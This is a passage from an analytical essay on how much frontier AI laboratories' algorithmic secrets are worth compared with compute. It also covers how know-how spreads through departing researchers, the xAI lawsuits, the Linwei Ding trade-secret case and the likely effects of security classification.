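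*Situational Awareness* also explains why secrets had not seemed very valuable before. Laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so anyone with enough money could build a fairly good model from public recipes. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, and Aschenbrenner expected a few of them to pull far ahead of everyone else.

### From a lead in time to a multiple of compute

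The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. With a gain of 3, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would otherwise have needed three times as much.

Suppose techniques improve by a factor *a* every year and a rival's techniques are *T* years behind the leader's. The leader's secrets then multiply the value of its compute by

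$$a^{T}$$

(The *g* in the earlier formula for the lag was the growth of effective compute, which includes extra chips. Here *a* covers techniques alone.)

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. A lead equivalent to ten times as much compute would have to be about 2.1 years, and one equivalent to a hundred times as much would have to be about 4.2 years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to about 1.8 times as much compute, and the tenfold and hundredfold advantages require leads of about 1.3 and 2.6 years.

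At Aschenbrenner's rate, a two-year lead makes secrets worth 10 times the compute, and a four-year lead makes them worth 100 times. His large multiples therefore depend mainly on the leader being "years ahead". In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind on benchmarks. If their developers were equally far behind in technique, the leader's secrets would be worth about 1.5 times the compute at his rate.

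That condition is doubtful, since a lag can also come from a shortage of chips. Buck and Anders point out in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that copying can also hide a gap in technique. Developers of open-weight models probably used a lot of distillation, so their models' scores make their algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

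A technique worth ten times the compute also differs somewhat from having the compute itself. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many customers. A technique that makes training cheaper helps with many of the experiments but doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to answer a customer's question. But a rival that learns a technique can use it in every later model at no extra cost, whereas it has to keep buying chips.

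### How fast techniques improve

The rate of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold increase a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 using updated data.

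He also concedes that the study's statistical model treated all laboratories as having equally good techniques on any given date. A laboratory with valuable secrets would break that assumption, so the study can describe the field's average pace but can't show how far ahead any one laboratory was.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

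$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the techniques. To estimate *k* separately, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, leaving out distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

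$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

Informal estimates mostly fall in the same range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of tenfold a year including later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and cautions that this guess could easily change.

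Patel and Han measured a much slower rate by experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Recipes and data together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year. The models were tiny by frontier standards, and Patel and Han expect some of the techniques to help more at larger scale.

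| Estimate | Improvement a year | Worth of a four-month lead | Lead worth 10 times the compute | Lead worth 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models, public recipes | 1.57 times | 1.2 times | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2.2 times | 1 year | 2 years |

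Even at tenfold a year, a four-month lead in techniques is worth far less than ten times the compute.

Some of this progress may not consist of secrets. Over the six years, better data gave Patel and Han's models a 12-fold gain, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. A laboratory can keep its data-cleaning methods secret, but it buys much of its new data from outside suppliers, who can also sell to its rivals. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. Patel and Han caution that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse data.

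### Why a catch-up rate does not measure secrets

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a far higher estimate. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year among models from 2023 to 2025. With the 60-fold rate, the formula would make a seven-month lead worth ten times the compute.

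The formula doesn't apply, however, because MIRI measured how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a result that somebody has already achieved. They can do this with published techniques, better public data and a stronger model's answers. Training on a stronger model's answers can look like a huge improvement in technique, because the compute for the copy doesn't include the compute for the original. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Nobody could have used that method to train the teacher, which had to exist first.

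A catch-up rate of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a developer a year ahead holds secrets worth 60 times the compute. If anything, the rate counts against secrecy, because it suggests that followers can soon reproduce a leader's results with far less compute, despite what the leader withholds.

Comparing two developers at the same moment would be more useful. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI's techniques and data may have been worth about five times the compute, and xAI made up for that by using more of it. This is more plausible than treating the gap as one month of a trend, which would imply an absurd improvement of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 240 million, times a year. But this is a single pair of models, and Epoch AI's author doubts that the gap reflects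 real progress in technique.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to identify which techniques had produced the 22,000-fold total gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They first took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time (an ablation), such as the choice of optimiser or the way the model encodes word order. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the actual total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped.

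They then compared Transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

Their fitted curves show how this works. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, and the rest falls as training compute *C* grows. For Transformers the rest falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>, and for LSTMs in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>. Setting the two errors equal gives a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the Transformer's compute:

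$$f \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement.

The other scale-dependent improvement they found is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any added compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. The difference matters more on larger training runs.

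At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold. Since gains multiply, the shares have to be shares of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%$$

Everything else together contributes about 2.6-fold.

Google's researchers published the Transformer, and DeepMind's published the Chinchilla result, so most of the gain in this reconstruction came from two techniques that any rival could read about. A developer that had kept all the other measured improvements to itself would have had an advantage equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute, after more than a decade of progress. The historical rate of progress is therefore a poor guide to what secrets are worth. The experiments could cover only published techniques, however,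 so they don't show that today's secrets are small.

The rate can also keep rising when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The relevant comparison for secrecy is with ordinary Transformers, because rivals already have them.

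Scale-dependent techniques favour developers with more compute, even when everyone knows the techniques. On the fitted curves, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 17% more avoidable error than the leader if both use LSTMs, and about 24% more if both use Transformers. Publishing the Transformer helped all developers, but especially those with the most compute.

Techniques whose advantage grows with compute are hard to hide from a rival whose compute is growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would then beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, so researchers could hardly miss it. With little compute, a researcher could easily mistake the small advantage for noise. A shortage of chips may therefore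 delay a rival's own discoveries as well as its training runs.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

All these figures for large models are extrapolated from experiments on very small ones. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute levels, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic.

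Small errors in the curves become large ones over that distance. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured results fixed at the small end, produced total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so that finding is considerably more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

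Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. It is uncertain how many developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, so the Chinchilla correction may have had less effect in practice than in theory.

The experiments cover techniques only up to 2023 and exclude reinforcement learning, and the reconstruction leaves out gains from better data. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it, but says the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, to 7-fold or 20-fold, rather than staying at 2-fold. If those studies are right, scale-dependent techniques account for even more of the progress.

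### Can efficiency cover a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference by using it more efficiently. To do so, the developer needs efficiency gains that the leader doesn't share. If both adopt the same technique and become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

A lab with less compute could gain an advantage by inventing better techniques, and scarcity does seem to encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient form of attention and a new reinforcement learning method. A leader may also hesitate to risk a huge training run on an untested idea. But developing techniques takes experiments, and the leader can run more of them and pay more for talent. The modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

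Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, because labs copy from each other and distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold rather than tenfold.

DeepSeek-R1 looks like a counterexample, but it shows only that a follower can get close to a particular model with much less compute, which is easier than keeping up with the leader's next one. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, and R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. But the compute figure for o1 is speculative, and DeepSeek had the benefit of going second.

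This argument addresses a slightly different question from Aschenbrenner's. It suggests that followers can't overcome a tenfold shortage of compute even if they get some of the leader's techniques, but it doesn't show what a leader would gain by keeping every technique secret. Measuring that gain requires comparing the two advantages directly. The compute gap in 2026 was about tenfold, while a four-month lead in techniques was worth between 1.2 and 2.2 times the compute. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the lead in techniques would have to grow to a year or more to match the compute gap.

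### New paradigms, scarce data and AI researchers

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that progress isn't always smooth, and a new paradigm can do things that the old one can't do with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case in their definitions. If the old technique's performance levels off below the target, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. The data wall is a plateau of this kind, so a secret way past it would be worth more than any number of chips.

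Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, so by Buck and Anders' count it kept the advance secret for ten months. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI therefore held a secret of about the size Aschenbrenner described for most of a year, at least for tasks of that kind. The advantage shrank quickly after o1's release, as DeepSeek released R1 only four months later, in January 2025.

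Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique. If so, a company can own a very valuable secret without realising it, which makes it hard to decide what to protect. By contrast, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. Three companies were keeping the same secret from everyone else, and it gave none of them an advantage over the other two.

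They think such secrets have since become rarer. They estimate that working inside a leading AI company in 2026 was about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers information useful for making AI safe, so a rival engineer might value inside knowledge differently.

The data wall has not stopped progress yet. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Developers kept making progress by using reinforcement learning and model-written data, as Aschenbrenner expected, but followers found these methods too. Patel and Han still warn that selecting better material from the same web pages can't go on forever. They did not test how far model-written data can replace new text, so the data-wall argument may return.

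AI systems that do AI research could change the calculation most. Suppose techniques improve threefold a year at human speed, and AI researchers then make the work ten times faster. A year now brings ten years' progress, and a four-month lead is worth

$$3^{10/3} \approx 39$$

times the compute. At that speed an ordinary lag would be enough for Aschenbrenner's multiples. Even if research only tripled in speed, a lead of about eight months would be worth ten times the compute.

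Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. Limited compute restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months, but the paper finds plausible ways around both obstacles.

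*The least understood driver of AI progress* is more sceptical, because some of the best past techniques brought gains only with larger training runs. It gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which techniques improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Automated AI researchers run on chips, so a rival with less compute could run fewer of them even if it stole every technique. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI was already speeding up research at frontier companies, perhaps noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to widen the gap within a few years. If that happens, secrets and compute will both become much more valuable.

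### The forecasts of leakage and divergence

*Situational Awareness* predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. It also predicted that the gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models would grow much wider over the next couple of years, with a few American laboratories far ahead unless their secrets leaked immediately. Both periods ended around June 2026.

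The divergence did not happen. In 2026 the best open-weight models still lagged by only three or four months, hardly more than before. No single American laboratory pulled far ahead of the others either. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so roughly four and a half months of progress separated the first model from the tenth.

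The prediction of a leak is much harder to score. As evidence, Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google, but that theft took place in 2022 and 2023. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed, without offering proof, that China was downloading American laboratories' research and code every night.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compares the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 2026. He finds that most of the forecasts about technology held up, including one that models would soon use far more computing on each answer, but most of the political ones did not. He also takes DeepSeek-R1 as proof that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. But R1's release shows only that DeepSeek had a working method, not how much of it came from papers, o1's behaviour, DeepSeek's own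 experiments or a leak.

The two predictions are also difficult to test together. If the laboratories had pulled far ahead, Aschenbrenner would have been right about the value of secrets, but since they did not, he could say that the secrets leaked. Showing that the secrets leaked, rather than that they were worth less than he predicted, would require evidence other than the short lag itself.

The lag does give a rough idea of how good the followers' techniques are. In the formula *g*<sup>*L*</sup> = *r*/*c*, split the follower's efficiency *c* into *d*, the gain from training on the leader's answers, and *q*, the quality of its own techniques compared with the leader's:

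$$d\,q = \frac{r}{g^{L}}$$

The earlier illustration assumed a tenfold compute gap, a four-month lag and effective compute growing tenfold a year, which makes *d* times *q* about 4.6. If copied answers make the follower's compute three to five times as efficient, *q* is between 0.9 and 1.5, so the follower's techniques are about as good as the leader's. If the leader's secrets were worth ten times the compute, *q* would be 0.1 and the gain from copied answers would have to be about 46-fold. Even if the true lag were eight months, the gain would have to be more than 20-fold, and no evidence on distillation suggests so large a gain across a broad set of skills.

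These inputs are rough. If the follower had a third of the leader's compute instead of a tenth, and copied answers tripled its efficiency, the leader's techniques would be about twice as good as the follower's. The lead could also be larger than it appears because of unreleased models.

If the techniques are nearly equal, a complete leak could explain it, but so could the other channels or independent discovery. American laboratories are also nearly level with one another, and few people would attribute that to Chinese espionage. Better evidence of a leak would be finding an unpublished technique in a rival's code, with the same arbitrary settings as the original, when a model's answers don't reveal that technique.

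## Researchers who change employers

A researcher who joins a rival laboratory can lawfully use the skill and judgement developed in the old job, but must leave behind documents, code and specific secrets. Proving that someone copied a file is fairly easy, but separating secrets from experience is much harder, because a researcher's experience partly consists of knowing what the old laboratory paid to find out.

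### What people know without writing it down

Suppose an engineer has spent a year keeping large training runs from failing. At her new employer she looks at a graph of a run and advises her colleagues to stop it and change one setting. Her advice may draw on a dozen failures that cost her old employer millions of dollars. She took no documents, and she may not remember which failure taught her what to look for.

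Tacit knowledge like this can determine whether a published method works. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published descriptions alone were not enough, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who knew how to build it.

Case studies of developers who set out to match OpenAI's GPT-3 after 2020 suggest that a shortage of compute held them back most, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train very large models. A lack of new algorithmic insights seems to have mattered less. This ranking is a judgement, but it fits the fact that OpenAI had described the model in a paper but did not release its training software.

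Some of that know-how later became available as software. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, code for training large language models, and several of the followers, including Meta, built on it. A student who had replicated the earlier GPT-2 claimed that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same. Sid Black, who helped build a model at the research collective EleutherAI, found such tools fast but frustrating to use and adapt. An engineer's knowledge of how to solve a problem is therefore most useful to a rival before somebody turns the solution into a tool.

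### Employment law in California and elsewhere

Most leading American laboratories are headquartered in California, where a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor after leaving, is void for almost all employees. Since 2024 this rule has applied even if the employee signed the agreement in another state. California courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets judges in some other states bar a person from a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets.

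The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also requires a court that restricts someone's new job to base the restriction on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "and not merely on the information the person knows". Laboratories cannot simply agree not to hire each other's staff, either. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a class action over such agreements.

Britain is less permissive, and its courts enforce non-compete agreements that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was barring some departing staff in London from joining competitors for six months to a year, while still paying them. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer compensates them.

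A six-month wait is longer than the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones, so many current secrets would lose most of their value before it ended. But an engineer who can rescue a failing training run will still be able to do so after six months at home. Paid waiting periods therefore protect specific secrets better than they protect know-how, and a laboratory that imposes them may find it harder to recruit.

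### xAI's suits over departing engineers

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. Even in California, then, a court can restrict someone's next job if there is evidence that they took confidential files.

xAI's case against OpenAI itself failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and pointed instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had accused two of them of taking source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. It did not claim that the recruiter had told them to, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret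 lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* explains.

Lin dismissed an amended version for good in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Most know-how would reach a new employer through conversations about past work, so her ruling leaves this channel largely open.

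A laboratory that gets past this stage still has to prove that its rival received the secret and used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses how hard it is to prove use inside an AI system. A stolen training technique leaves no readable trace in the weights. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide won an early injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive, partly because the start-up had developed similar technology so fast. Speed is weaker evidence among AI laboratories because they often match each other within months by lawful means.

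### How often researchers move

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

At those rates, about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's would leave in a typical year. If 50 people know a secret and one in five of those who leave joins a direct competitor, someone who knows the secret would join a competitor about once a year at Anthropic's rate and nearly twice a year at OpenAI's. In the earlier illustration, a secret shared by 50 people lasted 20 years on average. Ordinary job changes could shorten that to about a year if those who moved told their new colleagues what they knew.

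Far fewer people seem to move from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek has relied mainly on people trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of about 200 researchers on its papers had never studied or worked abroad, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

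A few moves may still matter a great deal, because a senior researcher can teach a whole team which lines of research are worth the compute. Average migration figures don't measure that effect. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025.

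### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding took documents as well as know-how. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

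The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card Google designed for its data centres. The secrets therefore concerned the hardware and software used to train and run large models, not the method for training a particular model.

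About a month after the copying began, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He spent five months in China from October 2022, meeting investors. His own company, Zhisuan, proposed to build systems for training large models, and he told investors that he could make an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also alleged that while he was away promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

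A grand jury indicted him in March 2024. At his trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Law, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). After 11 days, the jury found him guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

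On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, and each theft count 10 years (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

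The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department accused of providing Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

### Proving that a theft served a state

Prosecutors did not have to show that China had directed Ding. Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that the economic espionage statute requires neither foreign sponsorship nor actual disclosure. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), a thief need only intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit may be reputational, strategic or tactical.

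The prosecution failed to meet even this lower standard because its best evidence of intent came from after the alleged thefts. The theft charges rested on uploads that ended in April 2023. The best evidence that Ding was interested in working with Chinese state bodies, including his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, dated from that September and later. Chhabria would not infer from it what Ding had intended during the uploads. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors tried to rely on the December download instead, but the judge said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

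Ding's disorganisation also helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A competent agent acting on a government's instructions would probably look different, but would also be harder to catch.

Prosecutors have had mixed results elsewhere. They dropped a 15-year-old case against the Pangang Group mid-trial (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). Pangang was the first Chinese state-owned enterprise charged under the Economic Espionage Act. But a New York jury convicted Ji Wang, an expert on fibre lasers, of economic espionage for taking defence research that he hoped to use for a business in China (Justice Department, *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors can win a conviction even when the motive is commercial,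 if they can also connect the theft with a benefit to the state.

Sanctions don't require proof of whom a thief meant to benefit. The 2023 law that the State Department used covers companies that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The penalties came almost three years after Ding left Google, too late to keep the documents from anyone. His lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct. There is no public evidence that his files helped a Chinese laboratory train a better model.

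### What classification would change

If the government had lawfully classified Google's documents, prosecutors could have charged Ding without proving anything about China. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to keep national defence documents without authority, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each offence. Lawful classification would have required a government contract, a state project or a new law.

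Classification would also bind people who take only what they remember. People with clearances must keep classified information secret until the government declassifies it. Those with access to the most sensitive material must also submit relevant writings for review before publication, even after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

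| What the researcher carries | Trade-secret law | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Free to use | Free to use |
| A sense of what tends to fail | Mostly free to use, because a secret is hard to identify | Secret where it reveals classified results, but hard to police |
| A specific technique, remembered | The owner may sue, but has to prove disclosure or use | A crime to disclose it to an uncleared person |
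| Documents and code | The owner may sue, and theft is a crime | A crime to keep them without authority |

Classification would be weakest for the second row. A former employee can advise a new team against a bad idea without giving a reason, and investigators would struggle to show that the advice came from a classified experiment.

Clearances would also restrict daily life. Holders have to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and at RAND's highest security level for insights, a developer might ban some travel. The rules would not apply to people who had already left, so their effect would grow slowly as those people's knowledge went out of date.

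### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

Only American citizens can hold a security clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access, but not to Top Secret information. These rules are far stricter than the deemed export rules, which treat permanent residents like citizens. Ding was a permanent resident. So is Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, according to Mint. A clearance requirement would have kept both men from their work, but export controls on technology would not have.

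It would exclude many honest people too. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures show where people studied, not their citizenship, and they leave out researchers whose laboratories don't publish.

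For illustration, suppose half of the 63% who studied elsewhere have since become citizens. A clearance rule would then exclude about 31% of these researchers. If a laboratory's speed rises with the square root of its staff, it would work at

$$\sqrt{0.69} \approx 0.83$$

of its former speed and lose about four months of progress over two years, as much as the whole average lead over open-weight models in early 2026. If speed rises in proportion to staff, the loss is over seven months. Laboratories could reduce it by giving uncleared staff other work, and AI systems that do more of the research would make it smaller still.

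Foreign birth is also a crude guide to loyalty. The Manhattan Project depended on immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The spies inside it included Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

Some excluded researchers would take their skills to a rival. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist ties. It then kept him in the country for five years, long enough for much of what he knew about secret projects to go out of date. But the delay did little to reduce the value of his general ability, and after he went to China in 1955 he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

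More recently, Yu Xie and others found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The pandemic and better opportunities in China may explain part of the rise.

Citizens may leave as well. When Google worked on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage in 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest and about a dozen resigned. They objected to military work rather than to secrecy, and a dozen was a tiny share of the company. But if the few dozen people who understood a breakthrough faced lifelong restrictions, even five resignations could hurt. Higher pay might persuade some of them to stay, though they still couldn't publish or discuss their work with friends.

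China restricts its own researchers too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Such limits make it harder for American laboratories to recruit from China. They may also help to keep American know-how in America, because Chinese researchers there may be reluctant to go home if they can't be sure of being allowed to leave again.

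### Moves between cleared companies

Classification would do much less to stop people from moving between American companies that hold clearances for the same work. Defence companies like to recruit engineers who are already cleared, because a new clearance can take many months. If the government cleared several AI laboratories, each laboratory's cleared researchers would become more valuable to the others, and California would still let those researchers change jobs.

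A researcher could not lawfully explain one laboratory's classified technique to another laboratory that had no need to know it. Giving each laboratory its own compartment would enforce this for code and documents. But the researcher would still bring their judgement to the new employer. And if the government wanted the laboratories to work together, it would have reason to put them in the same compartment.

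No one at a Chinese laboratory could be cleared to hear about a researcher's classified work, and a single technical conversation there could lead to prison instead of a lawsuit. The researcher could still take a job there and use general skills, unless Congress also restricted foreign employment, as it has for former holders of certain intelligence posts. Classification could considerably reduce the movement of know-how to foreign rivals while leaving most movement among cleared American companies unaffected.

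## Published papers

A rival can learn a technique from a published paper without hiring anyone. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Google researchers, described the Transformer fully enough for any competent team to program its own version. Every rival can read such a paper the day it is published, and its authors can't take the information back.

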